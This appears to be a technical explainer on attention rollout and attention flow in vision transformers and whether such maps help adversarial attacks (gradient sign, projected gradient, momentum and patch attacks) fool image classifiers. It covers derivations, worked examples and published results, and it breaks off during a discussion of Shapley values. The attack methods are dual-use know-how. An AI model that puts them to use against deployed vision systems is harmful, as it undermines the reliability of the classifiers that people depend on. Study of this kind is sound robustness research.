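# Attention rollout and attention flow as guides for adversarial attacks on vision transformers

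## Vision transformers, attention and adversarial perturbations

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and mixing information among them, layer after layer. Attention weights set how much information each square takes from every other. Anyone who has a copy of the model can read these weights, and researchers often turn them into an attention map, which gives each region of the image a score. Attention rollout and attention flow each combine the weights from all the layers into one map. Both are attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

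An adversarial attack makes a small change to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Some attacks on vision transformers use an attention map to decide where, or how strongly, to change the image. The best known is the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) built around attention rollout in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. Judging what the map contributes requires knowing how a transformer computes attention weights and what an attacker can do without them.

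### From image to attention matrix

The standard design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which applied the Transformer, an architecture for machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. The model divides an image into patches. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels yields a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector, the patch's token. The model then adds a learned position vector to every token because attention by itself takes no account of order, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (Karim and Wildes, 2023) points out.

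One more token joins the 196. This class token corresponds to no part of the image: it starts as a learned vector, gathers information from the others on its way through the layers, and its final state is the input to the classifier at the end. So the model works on 197 tokens. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens instead works about as well, given a different learning rate. A model of that kind has no class token from which to start a map.)

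Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the version of attention that vision transformers inherited. For every token the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token with three learned matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. Stack the 197 queries as the rows of a matrix $Q$ and the 197 keys as the rows of $K$, and the attention matrix is

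$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. The softmax works on one row at a time: it exponentiates every score and divides by the row's total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate, since dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores would push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish.

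The matrix $A$ has 197 rows and 197 columns. Row $i$ contains the weights that token $i$ assigns to all the tokens, including itself, and these weights sum to 1. Multiplying $A$ by the value matrix $V$ gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens' values.

Each layer runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own learned matrices and so produces its own attention matrix. The layer joins the heads' outputs and passes them through one further matrix. ViT-Base, the smallest model in the 2020 paper, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single image produces 144 attention matrices with about 5.6 million weights in total. ViT-Large, with 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 384 matrices. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance across which each head gathers information. They found that in the early layers some heads gather it from most of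 the image, while others gather it from nearby patches. In the second half of the network, most heads gather information from across the image.

Attention is not the only route through a layer. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the tokens that enter layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$z'_{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_{\ell})) + z'_{\ell}.$$

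MSA is the multi-head attention just described, LN is a normalisation that rescales each token, and MLP is a small two-layer feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The added terms $z_{\ell-1}$ and $z'_{\ell}$ are residual connections, which carry each token forward unchanged, so attention and the feed-forward network only add corrections to it.

The simplest attention map, a single-layer map, takes the class token's row from one attention matrix, drops the token's weight on itself, and lays out the other 196 weights on the 14 by 14 grid. After the first layer, however, each token already contains information from other patches, so a high weight on a token in layer 12 may reflect content from elsewhere in the image. The row also leaves out the residual connection, the content of the values, and the effect of the feed-forward network. Rollout and flow combine matrices across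 layers to account for the mixing between tokens and the residual connection, but not for the values or the feed-forward network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout to produce the pictures in which they saw the model attending to the relevant parts of an image, but a set of example pictures does not test that claim.

### Perturbations that follow the gradient

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to an image $x$, limited in size or area, made so that the model misclassifies $x + \delta$. The limit is called the perturbation budget. Most adversarial work on vision transformers uses the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most $\epsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, a common $\epsilon$ for photographs is 16/255, or 16 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Within this budget, the attacker tries to maximise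 the loss $L(f(x+\delta), y)$, where $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct class, and $L$ is the function that training minimises.

The attacker's main tool is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $g = \nabla_x L(f(x), y)$. It has one entry for each of the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, and each entry tells how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

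$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Every value goes up by $\epsilon$ where the gradient is positive and down by $\epsilon$ where it is negative. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. The maximum norm limits each $\delta_i$ separately, so the loss rises most when every $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, for a total gain of $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why such tiny changes work, arguing that with enough input dimensions, many imperceptible changes add up to a large change in the output. The method was designed to be fast, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it does not search for the smallest perturbation that would work.

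One step assumes that the loss is close to linear over the whole allowed range, and it often is not. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\right),$$

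where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any value that has strayed beyond $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images from two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the final losses came out close together. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only the loss gradient would do much better. Attention weights are a different kind of information, so the conjecture does not rule out a gain from them, but it does suggest that plain gradient attacks are a demanding baseline.

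The momentum variant keeps a running total of past gradients. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1}).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much the gradients from earlier steps count, and $\mu = 0$ gives the plain iterative method. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients of different steps on the same scale. Momentum helps most when the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another. Perturbations computed on Inception v3, a convolutional network, fooled that model on every image with either method. On the related Inception v4, they succeeded on 22.8% of images with the plain method and 48.8% with momentum.

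All three attacks pass the gradient through the sign function, which discards its size. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) identifies this as the only difference between the fast gradient sign method and an ordinary gradient step. In *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in which a gradient of $(0.8, 10^{-8})$ becomes $(1, 1)$, so a value with almost no influence on the loss changes as much as one with a large influence.

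Multiplying each entry of a gradient by a positive attention score does not change the entry's sign. An attention map used this way therefore has no effect on a one-step attack that takes the sign of a single model's gradient, except where a score is exactly zero. In attacks with momentum, the map can have some effect, because scores that vary from step to step can change the balance between old and new gradients. A map can also matter if the attacker adds up the gradients of several models before taking the sign, as SAGA does, or if the map determines which pixels the attack may change.

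### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, and can also obtain its attention matrices with little extra computation. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and tries it on a target whose weights are unknown. Any attention map must also come from the surrogate, and it helps only if the two models rely on similar image regions.

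Adversarial perturbations transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a large set of attacks on the same 1,000 images with $\epsilon = 16/255$. Momentum perturbations computed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of the images and a vision transformer on 14.5%. The method of Han and colleagues, which keeps part of the gradient's size, fooled the same transformer on 25.9%. But it also averages gradients over several nearby images, so the comparison does not isolate how much taking the gradient's sign reduces transfer.

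Patch attacks have a different kind of budget, under which the attacker may make large changes but only to a small area, often one or a few patches, and must choose where that area goes. The size of the gradient is useful again for this choice. By the sum above, the expected gain from a small change to one patch is proportional to the total of $|g_i|$ inside it, so an attacker can rank patches by this total without using attention. This ranking is the natural alternative to an attention map, but it can be wrong, because the estimate holds for small changes and a patch attack makes large ones.

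Papers report the outcome of an attack as either robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly, or attack success rate, the share that it misclassifies. Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each model had classified correctly and attacked them with $\epsilon = 0.062$. Under the fast gradient sign method, ViT-Large with 16-pixel patches and 224-pixel images had a robust accuracy of 27.9%, which corresponds to an attack success rate of 72.1%.

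The two figures add up to 100% whenever they describe the same images, but both depend on which images are chosen. This model's accuracy on unaltered photographs is 82.0%, so on a random sample, an "attack" that changed nothing would already score about 18%.

Projected gradient descent reduced the same model's robust accuracy to 0.0%. An attention map therefore cannot raise the attack's success rate at that perturbation budget when the attacker has full access to one undefended model and can change every pixel. It could still help when the attacker has a smaller budget, takes fewer steps, can change only a few patches, targets several models at once, or cannot inspect the model.

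Heatmaps were used in attacks on convolutional networks before they were used in attacks on transformers. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an attack that uses an "adversarial saliency map", computed from the derivatives of the network's outputs, to choose which inputs to change. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) attacked the heatmap itself. Adding the heatmap to the usual loss raised the rate at which attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, from 67.8% to 78.7%.

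Both of those heatmaps measure how the input affects the network's output. Attention weights are computed inside the network, before any prediction or loss, so they could in principle contain information that the loss gradient lacks. If a map shows which parts of an image a model relies on, does it help an attacker choose where to perturb the image, beyond what the gradient already provides?

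## How attention is combined across layers

An attention map can help an attacker only through the information it keeps from the attention matrices, and different ways of building the map keep different information. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced both rollout and flow in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, for text rather than images. Their main test case was a small transformer, with six layers of eight heads, that read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural. They chose this task because it is clear which words the model should use. After "the key to the cabinets", it should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets".

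### Why one layer is not enough

In that model, the attention weights differed clearly from token to token only in the first couple of layers, and above the third layer they were almost uniform. By then every token contained information from the others, so it made little difference which of them the class token attended to.

The same mixing happens among image patches. By layer 7, the token for a patch showing a dog's ear may also hold content from the grass behind the dog, but a single-layer map assigns all of the token's attention weight to the ear.

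Some tokens attract attention only in certain layers. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports an example from a CLIP model, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. In layers 9 and 10, a few tokens attend mainly to themselves and to the class token. In layers 11 to 13, the same tokens become "sinks" that draw a large share of the attention of all 257 tokens. An attention map from layer 12 alone would mostly show where the sinks are. Tracing the attention weights back through the earlier layers replaces each sink's position with the positions it drew on, which is closer to what an attacker wants to know.

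### The residual correction

Both methods begin by correcting each layer's matrix for the residual connection. From here on, let $W_\ell$ be the attention matrix of layer $\ell$ averaged over its heads. If the values are the tokens themselves and the feed-forward network is left aside, the layer computes

$$V_\ell = V_{\ell-1} + W_\ell V_{\ell-1} = (W_\ell + I)\,V_{\ell-1},$$

where the rows of $V_\ell$ are the tokens after layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $W_\ell$ sums to 1 and so does each row of $I$, so the rows of $W_\ell + I$ sum to 2. Dividing by 2 gives the corrected matrix

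$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I.$$

The correction thus treats half of every token as coming from its own previous state and half as coming from attention. This equal split comes from the normalisation, not from measurement. In a real layer, learned matrices transform the tokens before the layer adds the result back. If that result is small compared with the token, much more than half of the token survives unchanged. The correction also ignores the feed-forward network, which moves nothing between tokens but can strengthen or erase what a token contains.

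Published formulas for rollout differ slightly. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) uses $I + W_\ell$ without halving the sum. Over 12 layers this multiplies every score by $2^{12} = 4096$ and changes no ranking. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, says that rollout ignores residual paths. That is wrong for the method as Abnar and Zuidema defined it, which includes them, though crudely, by giving them a fixed weight of one half.

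### Rollout and flow

The corrected matrices define a graph with one node for each token at the input and one for each token after every layer, which makes 13 × 197 = 2,561 nodes for ViT-Base. An edge runs from token $i$ after layer $\ell$ to token $j$ before that layer, and its weight is the entry of $A_\ell$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Each path from the class token after the last layer to a patch at the input is a route by which that patch's content could have reached the prediction.

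Rollout takes each weight as a proportion. If a token gets 0.3 of its content from a second token, and the second gets 0.8 of its content from a patch, then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the first token comes from the patch by that path. The score of a patch is the sum of such products over all paths that lead to it. A 12-layer model has about $10^{25}$ paths from the class token to any one patch, but nobody needs to list them, because matrix multiplication computes exactly this sum:

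$$\tilde{A} = A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1.$$

The class row of $\tilde{A}$ contains the scores. The rows of every factor sum to 1, so the rows of the product do too, and each score is the fraction of the class token's content attributed to one input token.

Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of an edge, like the width of a pipe. A flow assigns each edge an amount no greater than its capacity, and the amount entering each node between the source and destination must equal the amount leaving it. A patch's score is the largest total flow that can travel from the class token at the top to that patch at the bottom. A single path can carry no more than its smallest weight. These minima cannot always be added to get the score, because in a graph of three or more layers several paths may share an edge, and their combined flow cannot exceed its capacity. A maximum-flow algorithm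 finds the largest total separately for each patch, so capacity used for one patch is still available for the others, and the scores need not sum to 1.

An example with two layers and three tokens, class, $a$ and $b$, is small enough to do by hand. Let the corrected matrix of layer 1 be

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1\\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

with rows and columns in the order class, $a$, $b$, and let the class row of $A_2$ be $(0.6,\ 0.1,\ 0.3)$. Undoing the correction, by doubling the row and subtracting 1 from the class entry, gives the raw attention in layer 2: $(0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.6)$. A single-layer map would therefore favour $b$ over $a$ by three to one.

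For rollout, multiply the class row of $A_2$ by $A_1$:

$$a:\ 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.300,$$
$$b:\ 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.06 + 0.005 + 0.24 = 0.305.$$

The class token's own score is 0.36 + 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.395. For flow, replace each product by the smaller of its two factors. With only two layers no two paths to the same input share an edge, so here the minima do add up:

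$$a:\ 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.50, \qquad b:\ 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.45.$$

The class token gets 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.75.

| Map | class | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, uncorrected | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2, corrected | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rollout | 0.395 | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| Flow | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The large lead of $b$ disappears because the class token took in much of $a$ in layer 1 and kept most of itself in layer 2. Neither fact is visible in layer 2's attention to the patches. Rollout and flow both give $a$ and $b$ similar scores, but rank them in opposite orders. The main path to $a$ has weights 0.6 and 0.3, and the main path to $b$ has weights 0.3 and 0.8. Each path can carry a flow of 0.3, so the side paths break the tie, and flow ranks $a$ higher. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path, which gives 0.18 for $a$ and 0.24 for $b$, so it ranks $b$ slightly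 higher. An attacker who uses the scores as smooth weights would hardly notice the difference, but one who may perturb only the top-ranked patch would attack a different part of the image depending on the map.

The residual correction matters less to this comparison than tracing attention across layers does. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe their ViT-Large maps as a product of head-averaged matrices and mention no identity term. Multiplying the example's uncorrected matrices gives scores of 0.18 for the class token, 0.40 for $a$ and 0.42 for $b$. Compared with rollout, the class token's score falls by more than half, but $a$ and $b$ remain close together and in the same order.

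A patch's flow score is never lower than its rollout score. If every token passes content along in the proportions that rollout assumes, no edge carries more than its weight, so rollout's result is a permissible flow, though usually not the largest. No patch can have a flow score above 1, because the weights leaving the class token at the top sum to 1. A patch's score also cannot exceed the total weight that the tokens in layer 1 give it. If the layers in between have enough spare capacity, several patches can reach the same limit and tie. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's examples, where flow spread its scores over a group of highly attended tokens and rollout concentrated on fewer.

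### From the class row to a picture

The class row of $\tilde{A}$, without the class token's own entry, fills the 14 by 14 grid as in a single-layer map. The last step enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels. Chefer and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring scores. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) does the same, then rescales the result so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) uses nearest-neighbour enlargement, which gives all 256 pixels of a patch the same score.

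Rescaling and enlarging the map in different ways affects only its appearance when it is displayed, but can change an attack. If the map is rescaled so that its lowest score is 0, multiplying the gradient by the map makes the gradient 0 at that point. The sign of the gradient is then also 0, so that step of the attack does not change the pixel. With nearest-neighbour enlargement, the same happens to every pixel in the lowest-scoring patch. Dividing by the highest score instead keeps every positive score positive. No method of enlargement adds information. The map still contains only 196 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the image gradient, and it has no separate information about pixels within a patch or the three colour values of one pixel.

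Rollout is also differentiable, since it consists of sums and products of attention weights. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* fine-tuned a vision transformer by passing gradients back through the rollout map, so that the map came to resemble human attention. An attacker could likewise include the map in the loss and search for an input perturbation that changes it.

Rollout assumes that the model has a class token and that every layer has one matrix covering all tokens. Swin, a widely used family of vision transformers, has neither. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) applies rollout to a standard vision transformer but, for this reason, not to Swin-Tiny. Swin restricts attention to small windows, shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders, and progressively merges neighbouring patches. For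 a 224 × 224 pixel image, the common configuration starts with 56 × 56 = 3,136 tokens in 64 separate windows and ends with 7 × 7 = 49 tokens, whose average goes to the classifier.

Swin merges patches between stages, so the attention matrices from different stages have different sizes and cannot simply be multiplied. One could extend rollout to Swin by arranging each layer's windows in one large, mostly zero matrix, inserting a matrix for each merging step, and averaging the final rows. But each merging step is a learned mixture of four patches, and the attention weights don't show how much each patch contributes, so splitting the contribution equally would be another assumption.

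### Heads, small weights and the starting layer

Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads in each layer for simplicity. This gives equal weight to every possible choice of one head per layer. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are $12^{12}$ such combinations, about 9 trillion. Computing a separate rollout for each combination and averaging the results would give the same matrix as the rollout of the averaged heads.

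Heads differ in importance, so Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) argue in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* that a plain average distorts the map. *GMAR* (2025) makes the same objection and uses gradients to weight the heads. To study one head, Abnar and Zuidema use that head's attention matrix in its own layer and average the heads in all layers below, because each layer mixes its heads' outputs before the next layer receives them.

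Programmers have also tried taking the maximum or minimum over heads. The maximum keeps whatever any head attends to, and the minimum keeps only what all of them attend to. If one head of twelve gives a patch a weight of 0.6 and the others give it 0, the mean is 0.05, the maximum is 0.6 and the minimum is 0. *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, a widely copied implementation of rollout on GitHub, recommends the minimum, or the maximum combined with discarding the smallest weights. It claims that these work better than the mean, and the evidence it gives is a handful of example images.

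The usual setting discards most of the attention weights. A demonstration program on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and code, sets the lowest 90% of each layer's weights to zero by default. For 197 tokens, this leaves about 3,900 of the matrix's 38,809 weights, or an average of 20 per row. Removing the small weights makes the picture clearer, but it may also remove real information, since thousands of small weights together can carry more content than a few large ones.

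After discarding values, or taking the maximum or minimum across heads, the rows no longer sum to 1 and need renormalising. The Hugging Face program mistakenly divides each column by the total of the row with the same number, when it should divide each row by its own total. This affects the scores at the default discard setting, but not when heads are averaged and nothing is discarded, because all the totals are then 1. Two attacks described as using "attention rollout" may therefore use noticeably different maps, and a comparison between them is hard to interpret unless the papers report these settings.

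The last choice is which layer to start the product from. If it starts after the first layer, it scores the tokens entering that layer, not the original patches. This assumes that a token still represents the patch it came from, an assumption rollout was meant to avoid. But Mehri and colleagues found that DecompX, another attribution method, gave noisy maps when it started from the first layers of a vision transformer and better ones when it started later. They then added up maps from several starting points, all at the middle layer or later.

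Mehri and colleagues also describe vanishing scores, where repeated multiplication by small numbers leaves a map that is almost zero everywhere. This affects methods that replace attention weights with other layer-wise scores and do not keep the row sums at 1. Plain rollout scores cannot vanish this way because they always sum to 1, but they can provably lose contrast between patches as layers accumulate.

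### What the maps cost

Abnar and Zuidema give the running time of rollout as $O(d \cdot n^2)$, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. This is right for computing one row of the rollout matrix. The computation starts with the class row of the top layer's matrix and multiplies it by the matrix of each lower layer in turn, down to the first. Each step takes $n^2$ multiplications, so with 197 tokens and 12 layers, the 11 steps take about 430,000 multiplications.

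The published recursion instead builds the product from the bottom up and keeps the whole matrix, so each step multiplies two full matrices and takes $n^3$ multiplications by the ordinary method. The total is about 84 million, 197 times as many as the other version needs, and the running time is $O(d \cdot n^3)$. Either version adds little computation to an attack, since running ViT-Base once on an image takes roughly 17 billion multiplications and an attack also has to compute a gradient at every step. The main inconvenience is getting the attention weights, because fast "fused" implementations never store the matrices. The Hugging Face program switches these implementations off before it runs the model.

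Attention flow takes far more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give its running time as $O(d^2 \cdot n^4)$. The graph has about $d \cdot n$ nodes and $d \cdot n^2$ edges, so the bound corresponds to running a maximum-flow algorithm once for each of the $n$ input tokens, with each run taking time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges. For 197 tokens and 12 layers, $d^2 n^4$ is about 217 billion. This figure reflects worst-case growth rather than a count of actual operations, and solvers often finish much sooner. Maximum-flow algorithms are also hard to run in parallel, whereas the matrix multiplications in rollout run efficiently on graphics processors.

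In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) timed several methods on a ten-word sentence. Reading off raw attention took 0.123 seconds, rollout took 0.154, and their version of attention flow took 2.301. That version solves one flow problem for the whole sentence rather than one per token. The sentence has about 14 tokens, so the graph for an image with 197 tokens would have some 200 times as many edges. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their 2020 experiments because of the computation it requires, and the GitHub implementation lists it as unfinished. An attacker who recomputes the map at each of dozens of steps, for thousands of images, has a strong practical reason to use rollout.

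### Maps that depend on the class

Rollout and flow each produce one map per image, regardless of the class being examined. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the map may highlight both animals without showing which patches support "dog". It also does not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Attention weights are never negative, even when they carry content that lowers the score for "dog", so contributions that should cancel add up instead.

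The simplest remedy is the second method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, from 2021, which a different demonstration on Hugging Face calls "gradient-weighted attention rollout". Let $y_t$ be the model's output for a chosen class $t$, and $W_{\ell,h}$ the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. The method replaces the plain average over the $H$ heads with

$$G_\ell = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial W_{\ell,h}} \odot W_{\ell,h}\right)^{+},$$

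where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. An entry of the product estimates how much the class score would fall if that one weight became zero. Suppose a head gives two patches a weight of 0.4 each, and the gradient is 2 for the first and −2 for the second. Plain attention scores them equally, whereas here the first gets 0.8 and the second nothing.

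The method then combines the layers from the bottom up. It starts with $R = I$ and applies the update

$$R \leftarrow R + G_\ell R$$

for each layer in turn. This amounts to multiplying by $I + G_\ell$, as rollout does, but without making the rows sum to 1. The difference is greater than it looks. In rollout, attention and the residual connection always have equal weight. Gradients are often small, and then the identity dominates and paths that pass through several $G$ matrices contribute very little. In that case the map is close to a plain sum of the layers' class rows, and the tracing of content from layer to layer, which motivated rollout, has little effect on it.

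The earlier method, from 2020, uses relevance in place of the raw attention weight. Relevance propagation starts with one unit of relevance on the output for class $t$ and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, every output distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. In the version for linear layers, inputs with negative contributions get nothing. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, the first gets three quarters of the relevance and the second gets a quarter.

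Transformers break this scheme in two places. The first is the residual connection, which adds two vectors that may have opposite signs. If it adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, a proportional split assigns a relevance of 1,000 to one branch and −999 to the other. The total is still 1, but the numbers soon become too large to handle. The second is attention itself, which multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input, and there the proportional rule does not preserve the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two branches so that the total is preserved and neither branch gets less than nothing or more than the whole. With $S_{\ell,h}$ for the relevance that reaches the attention matrix of head $h$, the final map is the class row of

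$$C = \bar{A}_L \cdots \bar{A}_1, \qquad \bar{A}_\ell = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial W_{\ell,h}} \odot S_{\ell,h}\right)^{+}.$$

Unlike rollout, this method accounts for the values, the feed-forward networks and the final classifier, because the relevance passes through all of them.

An attacker can set $t$ to the correct class to find the patches that support it, or to a wrong class that the attacker wants the model to output. Both methods need a backward pass, whereas rollout needs only the forward pass that produced the prediction. A rollout map contains no derivatives, so if it improves an attack, the attention weights have added something that the gradient did not. If a class-specific map improves an attack, the improvement could come solely from the derivatives of the model's output that the map already includes. In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues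 (2025) computed both rollout and a gradient-weighted map on clean and attacked images, so the two kinds of map can be compared directly under attack.

### Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht apply the same idea to flow. Their method can take the capacities from any of three quantities, each averaged over the heads: the attention weights, the positive part of their gradients, or the positive part of the product of the two. In the third version, the capacities of layer $\ell$ form the matrix $G_\ell$ above. As published, none of the three includes the identity term for the residual connection, so even the version with plain attention weights differs from the flow of Abnar and Zuidema.

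The graphs also differ. Abnar and Zuidema compute flow from one chosen token to one input token at a time. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a "super-source" connected to every token of the final layer and a "super-target" connected to every input token, and give these extra edges a capacity equal to the number of tokens. They then solve a single maximum-flow problem and score each input token by the flow through it. This saves much computation, but flow through one input can now reduce the capacity available to others. Flow can also start from final-layer tokens that a classifier doesn't use if it predicts from a class token. For such a vision transformer, connecting the super-source only to the class token would match the prediction better.

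Solving one joint problem creates an ambiguity. Suppose an edge of capacity 0.5 leads into a token from which two further edges, also of capacity 0.5, lead to patches $a$ and $b$. The largest total is 0.5, but all of it may go to $a$, or all to $b$, or any division between them, and the scores depend on which solution the algorithm happens to find. The original method avoids this, since each of its scores is the value of a separate maximum, and a maximum has only one value. To remove the ambiguity, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty, called a log barrier, that grows without limit as the flow on an edge approaches zero or its capacity. They choose the flow $f$ that minimises

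$$-F - \mu \sum_{e}\left[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\right],$$

where $F$ is the total flow, $f_e$ is the flow on edge $e$, $u_e$ is its capacity, and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The penalty is strictly convex, so there is exactly one solution. In the example it divides the flow equally between $a$ and $b$. A smaller $\mu$ brings the total closer to the true maximum.

Because the solution is unique, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht can also argue that the scores are Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to divide credit fairly. They tested the method on five text datasets, including film reviews and news articles, but not on images.

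## What has been proved about rollout and flow

An attacker who relies on an attention map needs reason to believe that high scores mark important patches. The best-known argument for attention flow is a theorem that its scores are Shapley values. The main theorem about rollout is less encouraging, because it implies that multiplying many layers' matrices tends to make the class token's map resemble every other token's map.

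### Shapley values

Suppose a classifier's confidence in "dog" rises by 0.5 when only patch $a$ is visible, by 0.3 when only patch $b$ is visible, and by 0.6 when both are. The Shapley value divides the 0.6 between the patches by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they can be revealed. If $a$ comes first, it adds 0.5 and $b$ then adds 0.1. If $b$ comes first, it adds 0.3 and $a$ then adds 0.3. The averages are 0.4 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$.

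In general, a game has $n$ players and a payoff function $v$ that assigns a number to every coalition, or subset of players. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right],$$

where $R$ runs over all orders of the players and $P_i^R$ is the set of players ahead of $i$. No other rule meets four conditions at once. The credits must add up to the payoff of the full group (efficiency), a player who never changes the payoff must get nothing (null player), two players with the same effect on every coalition must get the same credit (symmetry), and the credits in a sum of two games must be the sums of the credits in each (additivity).

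Removing one patch at a time fails the first condition. In the example, it credits $a$ with 0.3 and $b$ with 0.1, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. If either of two patches were enough for the prediction, it would credit both with zero, even though an attacker would have to change both.

A fast algorithm for exact Shapley values would be valuable, since computing them for 196 patches takes up to $2^{196}$ payoffs, about $10^{59}$. However, a proof that a map consists of Shapley values is only as informative as the payoff used to define them, because any list of numbers, even random patch scores, is the Shapley values of some game. If a coalition's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' numbers, each player adds exactly its own number in every order, so that number is its Shapley value.

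### The flow game

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) treats the tokens of a single layer as players and defines a coalition's payoff as the flow through its members. In their proof, they run a maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole graph and keep that solution, so blocking a token removes the flow that leaves it. They argue that this does not change the flow through the other tokens, because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them. A token therefore adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, and this amount is its Shapley value. The players must all come from one layer, because the same unit of flow passes through every layer and would otherwise be counted several times.

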